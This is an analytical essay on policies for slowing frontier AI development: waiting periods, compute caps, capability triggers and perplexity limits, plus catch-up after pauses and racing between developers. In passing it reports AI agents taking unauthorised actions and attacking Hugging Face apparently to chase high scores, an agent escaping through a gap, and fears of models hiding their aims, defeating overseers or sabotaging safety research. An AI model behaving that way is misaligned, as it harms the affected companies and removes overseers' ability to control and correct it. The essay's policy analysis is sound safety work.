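A waiting period limits which models a company may use for AI R&D. In annawang's version, the rule covers a model family once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. A developer that wrongly claims a model is exempt faces a penalty. In an emergency, an auditor can release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that is already causing damage.

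The rule deliberately does not restrict training. If each wait also blocked training of the next version, annawang argues, developers would submit fewer versions for testing.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean call this type of rule a deployment lag and distinguish it from a freeze. Under a six-month lag, a company may use models once they are six months old, so the permitted model keeps improving. Under a freeze, regulators set a capability level, and no model above it may do AI R&D, however old it becomes. Either rule can apply only to a company's internal use or extend to outside customers.

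### How a compute cap works

A compute cap limits how much computing power goes into improving AI, regardless of which models are used for that work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative company that uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities R&D, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that does not improve capabilities. In the paper's example of a paced company, capabilities R&D falls to 19%, while serving customers rises to 51% and the other research to 11%.

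On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026), also under the title *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure in four steps:

1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with details such as who started it, on which kind of chip, and with what code and data.
2. It converts the hours on different chips into one unit and sorts the jobs by whether they improve capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.
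3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of a random sample of the projects that it has classed as not improving capabilities.
4. An outside auditor checks the figures.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in the "intelligence explosion", the rapid run of improvements they expect once AI automates AI R&D. That is several times the effect of a 60-day wait. The estimate's credibility depends on how much computing power affects research speed.

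*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) suggests that a lab with about 3.5 times a rival's computing power might do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the chips give twice the speed. Under this rule, cutting capabilities R&D from 64% of computing power to 15%, a little under a quarter of its original share, would roughly halve the speed of research. A milestone that was a year away would then take about two years, which is fairly close to Larsen and Dean's estimate.

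The effect could also be stronger. In a modified version of the AI Futures Project's model, cutting R&D computing power to a tenth makes progress about six times slower (with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8), compared with only about three times slower under the square-root rule. One reason for the difference is that the simulated cut also shrinks the final training runs, so the company finds fewer ideas and has less computing power to turn them into models.

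*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives another estimate, based on how growth in computing power affects a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. Time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates. If algorithmic progress comes from experiments that need chips, halving the growth of computing power would also halve the growth of the time horizon. This assumes there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more chips. If that assumption is wrong, caps on computing power will cause less delay than estimated.

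Caps and lags also act at different times. A cap takes away most of a company's experiments on the first day. A two-month lag slows research only slightly at first, because a two-month-old model is nearly as good as the newest. As a made-up example, if better models double the speed of research every six months, using a two-month-old model makes research about 21% slower. If they double it every two months, the same lag halves the speed. The lag therefore becomes more effective as takeoff gets faster and the need to slow it grows.

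elifland and romeo rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. A Californian bill introduced in December, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, takes this approach. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of its sponsors, say that both limits would start in April 2027, but the bill does not yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the lag. They think, "quite optimistically", that it might buy a year or so.

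### How a capability trigger works

A capability trigger causes no delay until a model becomes dangerous. The company or a regulator sets a threshold in advance, evaluators test each new model against it, and a model that crosses it may not proceed until the safeguards are good enough. In one popular form, the company must present a safety case, a reasoned argument that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors are unconvinced, development stops until the company answers their concerns.

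It is hard to estimate how many days of delay a rule will cause if it stops a company when a trigger is met. The expected delay is roughly the chance that the trigger stops the company when it should, multiplied by how long the stop lasts. The stop could last for years, but it may never happen if evaluators miss the danger or give in to pressure.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, expects this kind of failure. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on contestable judgements while companies pressed them for approval, and he fears that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". If he is right, a capability trigger could create false reassurance even while everyone appears to follow the rules.

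Even a perfect test of whether a model is too dangerous to deploy would not satisfy Westover. He argues that a company that stops just short of the threshold still has the recipe for a dangerous model, which spies may steal. The company may also try to stop too late because stopping is harder than it expected. Other countries would find a promise to stop later less believable than an immediate stop that requires sacrifice, and waiting to stop suddenly would leave them little time to negotiate. Companies would also have a reason to avoid public releases and tests that reveal what their models can do, so outsiders might know less about the newest models.

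Capability triggers still have several advantages. They barely restrict companies while models are harmless, so a company that doubts the danger can agree to one without giving up current business. They tie each stop to a stated risk, whereas a 15% cap or a 60-day wait applies to safe and unsafe research alike. If Amodei is right that safety researchers can do more with stronger models, time gained near the threshold is also worth more than time gained earlier. A trigger can also hold a model back until the problem is solved, whereas a waiting period may end before then.

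*We're Not Ready*, an older essay on pausing and company safety policies, puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10% and warns that even decades might not be enough to prepare. Even so, it expresses uncertainty about a partial pause, though it would support the whole world pausing at once.

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra offers some evidence of how triggers work in practice. OpenAI began releasing the model about four weeks after the "Critical" warning. The threshold led to better safeguards and perhaps a short delay, which is more than Westover's argument might suggest. But OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, so a stop lasting years was never likely.

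Westover favours rules that apply immediately, such as a six-month lag or a strict compute cap, as a stopgap while researchers develop better ways to judge risk. This order seems sounder if the forecasters' dates are even roughly right, because restrictions triggered by risk assessments could easily come too late while the science is immature. Governments could still keep the power to block a particular model, which Lifland also supports.

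### How effort moves to whatever is not limited

A company barred from one kind of capability work has a strong incentive to do more of another. This substitution lowers *w*. The clearest current example concerns an OpenAI proposal to limit models by their perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Testers give the model a passage it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. They average the logarithms of those probabilities and reverse the sign to get the log-perplexity, or loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. With natural logarithms, a log-perplexity of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, as if the model had to choose between two equally likely tokens at each step.

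In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. He regards progress in prediction as the main source of new abilities. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone.

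But perplexity describes a model at the end of pretraining, and Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but warned that a limit on loss would be easy to game and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

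That shift could do more harm than just shortening the delay. Both companies halted reinforcement learning after their agents took unauthorised actions, and the evaluators who studied the Hugging Face attack thought the agents were trying to get high scores. If a perplexity limit moved chips and researchers into reinforcement learning, companies might stay within the limit while the behaviour that prompted the summer's halts became more common.

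OpenAI's history suggests that a perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed most of the company's progress through late 2025. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the published scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

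Pretraining may again have become an important source of progress, in which case limiting it would cause more delay today. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the scores of 13 OpenAI models on text from the company's own codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The test set is small, and Mowshowitz notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. If the acceleration is real, a lasting halt to pretraining would reduce progress by more than the 6% implied by Anthropic's short delay.

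Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that later training alone could turn present pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers. These models could then probably build even smarter AI despite the limit. They also show how a company might evade the limit. A very capable model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but there are subtler ones.

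Scores are hard to compare even when labs report them honestly. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so each token is easier to predict and Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit. Measuring loss per character would remove this distortion.

Larsen and colleagues would still welcome the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance, but Pachocki's proposal does not provide for one. They argue that the limit's gaps make it incomplete, and that developers could add limits on later training once they had accepted a common standard. Their argument is persuasive as long as the first limit does not use up the political will for the others.

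Laws also have gaps. The Californian bill exempts models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations from both its cap and its lag. Lifland and colleagues warn that, because software has improved so fast, a new model below this threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A company could use the small model for its AI R&D and still comply. It might also benefit from research by start-ups, which could use the newest frontier models without a lag or adding to the developer's share under the cap.

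Moving computing power to safety research does not necessarily delay new capabilities either. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In this model, new capabilities arrive later if the extra safety work takes chips from capability research, but not if it takes them from customers.

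In Gan's baseline, safety work that draws early on customers' chips lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Also cutting capability research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. These estimates depend on his assumptions about how reliably more computing power produces useful safety research, which is much less certain than the calculation of the delay.

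## Safety work during a pause and catching up afterwards

Delay lowers risk only if security, monitoring and alignment improve relative to capability before a dangerous model arrives. If a pause slows safety work and capability work equally, the world faces the same danger a little later and is no better prepared for it.

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) gives the basic case for slowing down: "Safety progress takes time." Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, adds that this would hold even if AI did most of the safety research, because the amount of time the AI had would still matter. How much a pause can achieve therefore depends on how long the safety work takes, and some kinds take far longer than others.

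### Repairs and research

OpenAI closed the gap behind its September escape within eleven days, and Anthropic's summer repairs took several weeks. Engineers can tell when repairs like these are finished by trying to get through the gap again. A short pause can cover the whole repair, and an agent that isn't running can't use the gap in the meantime.

Showing that a very capable model is aligned is much harder, and Westover doubts that anyone yet knows how. A model may behave well in tests but differently elsewhere, and a training method that works today may fail on stronger models. If the research takes ten years, a six-week pause covers about 1% of that time.

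Anthropic wants to use its own delay for both security and alignment work. Six weeks may be enough to finish some security projects, but for alignment one can reasonably expect at most somewhat better training of a single model.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's post about the delay, Archimedes asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one group of models and be moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader thought that someone would blow the whistle on such a trick. Anthropic's transfer of staff to safety projects is a more useful sign than the restart date, provided the staff stay long enough to finish something.

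### What a year or two is worth

In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure, because researchers finally have models worth studying. He compares safety research on 2023 models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. If so, most of the year or two he wants would have to come from slowing AI development.

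Lifland thinks a year or two of slowdown is far too short to make the risk very small, which he believes would take many years. He also believes researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He has already allowed for the companies' "nebulous" plans to speed up safety research with AI.

Amodei and Lifland are partly talking about different goals. If two years of work cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 8% (invented numbers), Amodei could fairly say that the work had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland could fairly say that 8% was still intolerable. But in November Amodei made the stronger claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

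Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz reads him as relying on operational excellence and moderate caution, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

Careful engineering works well when people can see a failure and correct it, as OpenAI did in September. It is less clear that this would work for a model that can hide its aims or defeat its overseers, because people might not get a second attempt. A year or two of safety work would probably provide a good deal of protection against failures people can observe, but nobody has strong grounds for expecting it to solve the harder problem of controlling a model like that. Lifland's estimate is therefore the safer one to plan around for that problem.

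### Whether researchers need stronger models

If safety researchers learn most from the newest models, a pause may slow them down too. The AI researcher Nora Belrose (2023) made this argument in *AI pause will likely backfire*, six months after the open letter. She starts from the idea that nobody gets a complex system right the first time, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, choose a correction and see whether it works. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well.

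She uses the years before GPT-3's release in 2020 as a historical test. Safety researchers then had no general-purpose model to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. In her view, this work taught them very little about how to align powerful AI, and it spread some misleading ideas. She expected a pause to bring back that stagnation.

Belrose and Amodei thus largely agree about 2023, when researchers had little left to learn from the available models or the models were too weak for them to learn it. But her comparison with researchers before 2020, who had no general model, fits 2026 badly, because researchers in a pause today would still have models that can break into companies and coordinate by the hundred. After the summer's incidents, nobody could plausibly claim that such models are already about as aligned as they could be. Researchers would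 have enough to study during a pause of a year or two, and certainly during one of six weeks.

Her argument is stronger over longer periods. Some failures may appear only in models stronger than today's, and researchers cannot test a fix for a fault that no existing model has. That suggests pausing later, once the dangerous model or something close to it exists.

### Bostrom on when to pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked this idea out in most detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs two ways for people now alive to die. Every year without superintelligence, people die of diseases and ageing that it might have cured. But every year of waiting also gives safety researchers time to reduce the chance that it kills everyone. His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it. Launch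 should wait until another year's fall in AI risk no longer outweighs another year of ordinary deaths:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here *t\** is the best waiting time in years, *p₀* is the initial risk, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a fifth each year, the formula gives a wait of about seven years, which brings the risk just below 10%. If the initial risk is 5%, the formula gives a wait of zero.

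Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety work proceeds at a constant rate. Before the critical system exists, researchers make moderate progress by studying its weaker predecessors. Once they have the real system, he expects a "safety windfall", because they can probe it directly and use its abilities in their research. He expects the fastest gains to last for weeks or months, and quick progress to continue for perhaps another year. Progress then falls back to about the earlier rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow. On these assumptions the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to move quickly towards the capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

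The windfall is an assumption of the model, so the recommended pauses are only as reliable as that assumption. The results also depend on counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom wrote in the discussion under the LessWrong forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* that he would not argue that this is the correct stance. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept much longer waits to reduce the risk of extinction.

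Alexander (2026) gives similar advice in *Against SURA*, but from a different starting point. He would prefer a global pause, but if that fails, he wants safety-minded companies to save their lead over other developers until the last possible moment, then use it to do alignment research with AI on the brink of superintelligence. He admits the plan is dangerous. Carlsmith's earlier essay *AI for AI safety* discusses a possible "sweet spot" at which AI is strong enough to help greatly with safety research but not yet able to disempower humanity. Carlsmith doubts it would last long and warns that models might sabotage the research or that people might fail to evaluate it properly.

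A company that waits until the last moment to pause also has to recognise that moment. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends stopping earlier, provided the company moves its capability researchers to alignment and product work and resumes training if nobody else stops. The company then gets some safety work done even if its pause fails to persuade anyone.

The practical difference between pausing early and pausing late may now be small, and anyone who accepts the dates in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) has little reason to save a pause for later. Jurkovic puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nothing slows development. He thinks that in many of the scenarios where the leading company fails to solve alignment, avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or aggressive pacing within the next 6 to 12 months.

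Anthropic's postponement of pretraining gives its researchers six more weeks with the models they already have. Its 14-day waiting period comes after training, so researchers can spend it studying the new model. If access to the newest model matters as much as Bostrom and Alexander think, each day of the waiting period should improve safety more than a day of postponed pretraining.

### How catch-up works

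Besides shortening the delay, catch-up can make progress more abrupt. It typically happens in five steps:

1. Chipmakers keep improving and delivering chips while training is on hold.
2. Researchers keep finding better algorithms, often through small experiments that the pause doesn't cover.
3. Companies collect and generate more training data.
4. Money from customers and investors continues to arrive.
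5. When the pause ends, the company puts all of this into a larger or more efficient training run than the one it postponed.

Chip time left unused during a training pause is lost and can't be saved for later. A company resumes with more or better chips because new ones arrived during the pause, and it would have had those anyway. It catches up by skipping the smaller run and going straight to the larger one that the new chips allow.

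Belrose estimated hardware's contribution from the trend between 2006 and 2021, when the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. After a ten-year pause, the same money would buy 16 times as much. On the same trend, it would buy about 15% more after six months and 3% more after six weeks. Improvements in algorithms would compound these gains. As a hypothetical example, if researchers also made training 20% more efficient during a six-month pause, the first training run afterwards would be equivalent to one with about 38% more computing power.

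Algorithmic progress is the hardest part of AI development to restrain. Carlsmith points out that governments can monitor large quantities of chips much more easily than research. As algorithms improve, any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more powerful, which limits how long a pause can remain effective.

Catch-up alone cannot make a dangerous model arrive earlier than it would have without a pause. At worst, progress returns to its old path and erases the delay. But AI then passes through several levels of capability in quick succession, which gives researchers less time to find faults at each one. Belrose thinks almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment comes from sudden jumps of this kind, so she believes a pause could leave the world worse off than no pause, even if alignment research made some progress in the meantime.

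Developers or regulators could limit the jump by lifting a pause gradually. Belrose doubts that politics would produce a careful schedule, and notes that the permitted hardware would still improve faster during the phase-out than it would have otherwise. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that a slowdown should be designed to take the world slowly through the range of capabilities where work to reduce risk is most effective. A pause that ends just before that range, followed by a rush through it, would shorten the time available for that work.

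### Has catch-up happened in other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that had grown steadily, paused because of an outside cause such as a war or a law, and then grown unusually fast because some important input had improved in the meantime. He examined several hundred graphs of technological progress, drawn from 21 case studies and a database with 135 entries, and concluded that there were no examples of this pattern.

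The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as war diverted industry. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of extremely rapid progress followed. Even then the record did not quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

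Other cases looked similar but had different causes. Optical cable capacity stagnated and then jumped back to its trend, but the delay came from the technology itself, because the next generation needed three separate changes to work together. Alcohol production in the United States was a promising case, since Prohibition banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industry in general improved. Heninger found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in costs. A commenter on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggests the growth of the US navy between the world wars as another possible case, though the other great powers' navies did not follow the same pattern.

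Heninger suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely. Investors and skilled staff leave a field that a ban has made less promising, and staff in particular take time to return. A ban on AI would also reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. He concludes that catch-up is plausible but should not be expected by default, and that AI development would more probably resume at a similar or slower rate.

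According to one reply on AI Impacts' site, most technologies advance only as fast as research on the technology itself, so stopping that research leaves little to catch up with. AI may be different because its main constraint may be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on Heninger's sample. The land speed record, his one partial match, also depended on an input that improved for other reasons.

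wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, fears the opposite of catch-up. On this account, investment drives progress in the short run and depends on momentum, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. wolajacy regards that as a disaster. For someone who wants more time for safety research, it would mean that a pause caused more delay than planned. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the chance of AI development staying stopped for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

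These arguments apply very differently to short and long pauses. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* explains that a limit on training leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can largely return to where they would have been. A voluntary six-week halt easily meets the first condition because the company has already chosen the restart date, and it gives investors and staff no time to leave. Heninger's reasons for doubting catch-up therefore hardly apply to Anthropic's delay, but very few improvements can accumulate in six weeks. Pauses of about a year may be the most dangerous, because they are long enough for many improvements to build up and perhaps too short to drive investors away.

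Bostrom lists catch-up among many ways a badly designed pause could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Incomplete rules may produce "safety theater", in which paperwork crowds out work that reduces risk. An exemption for national security could push development into the military, with less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. A temporary halt could also become permanent. Some of these dangers exclude each other, since a permanent pause cannot be followed by a burst of training. He thinks a leading developer avoids many of the problems if it uses some of its own lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no new bureaucracy and the pause ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause could not last long, though, because present leads are so short.

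### A toy example

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects combine. Suppose a dangerous model will arrive in 12 months, and making it safe requires 24 months of safety work at the normal rate. Without a pause, researchers complete half the work before the model arrives.

Now suppose the developer halts all capability work for two months while safety work continues. Without catch-up, the model would arrive after 14 months, but catch-up cancels half the delay, so it arrives after 13. By then, researchers have completed 13 of the 24 months of safety work, or 54%.

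The change in completed safety work is:

change = *L* × (*p* − *c* × *q*)

*L* is the length of the halt, *p* is the speed of safety work during it, *c* is the share of the delay that catch-up cancels, and *q* is the speed of safety work in the months lost to catch-up. For both *p* and *q*, normal speed is 1. In the example, the change is 2 × (1 − 0.5 × 1), or one month.

| Case | Safety work done in time | Share of the 24 months |
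|---|---|---|
| No halt | 12 months | 50% |
| Two-month halt, no catch-up | 14 months | 58% |
| Two-month halt, half the delay lost | 13 months | 54% |
| Two-month halt, all the delay lost | 12 months | 50% |
| Half the delay lost, safety work twice as fast during the halt | 15 months | 63% |
| Half the delay lost, safety work also stops during the halt | 11 months | 46% |

A halt could do harm if a company shut down the computing clusters that its safety researchers also use. OpenAI's decision in August to move safety and alignment work into its new environments first was therefore sensible.

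The timing of a pause can matter as much as how much of the delay developers later make up. Suppose the dangerous model is a year away, and better models double the speed of safety work in the last six months. Without a pause, researchers complete the equivalent of 18 months' work at the normal speed. A two-month pause today adds two months at the normal speed, but if developers then make up half the delay, researchers lose one month at double speed, and the total stays at 18. If developers made up the whole delay, the total would fall to 16, which is the kind of loss Belrose fears. A two-month pause during the last six months, with half the delay made up, would raise the total to 20.

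Anthropic's delay is a weaker halt, which seems to stop only about 6% of the company's progress. A two-month halt of this kind would delay the model by less than four days, and catching up afterwards would reduce that to less than two. But if the company moved enough people to make safety work 50% faster for those two months, it would gain a month of safety work. Almost all the benefit of such a narrow halt comes from moving staff, which a company could do without announcing a pause.

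The amount of work required matters most. If the job takes 13 months instead of 24, the original two-month halt is exactly enough to finish it. If it takes ten years, the same halt raises the completed share from 10% to just under 11%. Some work may help before it is complete, as better monitoring does, but a method for proving that a model is aligned may be of little use when only a tenth finished.

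## How companies and countries outside the pause respond

When one developer pauses, the others can legally continue, and one of them may build the dangerous model first. In that case, the pause delays the dangerous model by less time than the company gave up. Some of the company's safety work may also be wasted, because it applies only to the company's own models.

If the leading developer pauses, some rivals may slow down too, because they share its safety concerns or because its halt takes some pressure off them. Others may have depended on the leader's work. Followers read its papers, and some train their models on answers from its models, which is called distillation. If the leader stops producing better models, they eventually run out of things to copy.

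### How large the leads are

Amodei says that American frontier companies are usually within a few months of each other and "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes. Parrack says the American lead over China in AI research is only a few months.

A company's best model may be one it has not released, so its lead may be longer than it looks to outsiders. But leads can disappear quickly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, copy research secrets or distil American models, and he thinks frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state.

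RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, believes that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently made distillation much harder and that Chinese companies are falling behind as a result. If so, copying was a large part of why those companies had stayed so close behind.

A company that pauses alone therefore has to worry about American rivals before Chinese ones. A rule that covered every American company would leave only Chinese rivals to worry about, and on these estimates they are between a few months and a year behind.

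### Spending a three-month lead

Suppose the leader would build a dangerous model in 12 months and its closest rival in 15. In one case, the leader now stops all capability work for two months, and in another it stops for four.

| Case | Leader arrives | Rival arrives | First to arrive | Delay for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | Month 12 | Month 15 | Leader, by 3 months | None |
| Two-month halt | Month 14 | Month 15 | Leader, by 1 month | 2 months |
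| Four-month halt | Month 16 | Month 15 | Rival, by 1 month | 3 months |
| Four-month halt; rival works 25% faster during it | Month 16 | Month 14 | Rival, by 2 months | 2 months |
| Four-month halt; rival halts too | Month 16 | Month 19 | Leader, by 3 months | 4 months |

If a rival keeps working while the leading developer pauses, the pause delays the technology by the length of the pause or of the developer's lead, whichever is shorter. If the lead is three months, for example, a fourth month of pausing adds no delay and lets the rival finish first.

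The rival might do a little worse than the table suggests, because it can learn from the leader's existing models only until it draws level after three months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab does research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese lab of equal capability. If so, the Chinese lab would move at roughly half the American speed for the last month of the four-month halt, and would end it about two weeks ahead instead of a month.

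Being overtaken matters most if the rival is less careful. RogerDearnaley gives the example of a company that thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the technology quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. He argues that stopping alone is a bad bet for such a company, but that depends on how much the halt reduces risk and how likely it is to let a rival finish first. Suppose the company would certainly have finished first without a halt, and halting cuts its own risk of disaster from 20% to 15%. The halt then lowers total risk as long as a rival's chance of finishing first stays below 20%. A two-month halt with a three-month lead could easily meet that condition, but a four-month halt probably would not.

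In these examples, all capability work stops, which did not happen in any of the 2026 halts. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement shortens its lead by only two or three days. A pause that narrow barely slows development, so it is very unlikely to make a company lose a race, but it also does little to delay the danger.

### Racing to the precipice

The example holds each developer's level of caution fixed, but competition may change that too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one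 by taking fewer of them.

Only the winner's caution affects the outcome. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

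The researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins and chooses

*s* = *Δ* / *e*

where *Δ* is its lead over the second team. (If *Δ* is larger than *e*, it chooses complete safety.) With any more caution, the leader would tempt the second team to cut its own precautions and overtake. At maximum enmity, a leader that is 0.6 ahead accepts a 40% chance of disaster, and one that is only 0.2 ahead accepts 80%.

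The model doesn't include pauses, but its formula suggests a drawback to pausing alone. If the second team catches up during a halt, the gap *Δ* shrinks and the leader takes fewer precautions in the final stretch. A company that uses up most of its lead early may have to rush when rushing is most dangerous, so its safety work during the halt has to reduce risk by more than the later loss of caution adds.

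The model's most surprising result concerns information. With *μ* set to 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rivals' cannot tell whether cutting a precaution would win the race, so it chooses a moderate level of precaution. If it knows that a rival is close behind, it cuts precautions much further. A team that knows only its own capability takes the greatest risks when it is weak, and sometimes all the teams are weak at the same time.

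The model is not an argument against outside inspections of AI companies. The harmful information in it is about how capable rivals are, and the teams make no promises that an inspector could check. They choose their precautions once and cannot stop, respond to a rival or improve their safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better coordination might let teams agree to move away from the dangerous equilibrium.

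They also assume that precautions always slow development. Parrack doubts this, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If steadier work avoids such setbacks, a careful company may fall only slightly behind, or not at all.

### When developers can stop and watch each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any moment, from a complete stop to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than that maximum. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, a disaster becomes possible, and generally becomes more likely as the excess grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

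Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances to a chosen distance beyond the safe level, then waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. If the firms are level and not too far beyond the safe level, both pause. A leader can therefore have a selfish reason to pause alone, because its own model creates the danger and it can start again when the follower draws level.

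In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether firms race or hold back together depends on the risk of disaster. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint restraint is not. When it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and which one firms settle into depends heavily on what they expect of each other. A visible halt might do the most good in this middle range by changing those expectations, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model this effect.

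Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If a firm can hide new capabilities until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it has more reason to speed up. This result is nearly the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can respond to what they see. Real companies watch each other for months or years, which makes this model the better guide to a pause. But it has only two firms, and safety research proceeds at the same speed whatever they do. A third firm could break the arrangement, and a company that moved its staff to safety work could improve on it.

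*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is gloomier. In its model, a catastrophe harms every competitor no matter who causes it, so the danger cancels out of each competitor's decision about whether to move first. The disagreement is over whether stopping makes disaster less likely or only changes who causes it. A leader far ahead of everyone else can reduce the risk by stopping, at least for a time, but a company with a rival two weeks behind can do very little alone.

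Companies might also race for reasons unrelated to their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into the preference for earlier gains, the harm that falls on others, and competition with rivals. If every rival halted, the competitive pressure on a company would ease, but the company would still be just as impatient for profit.

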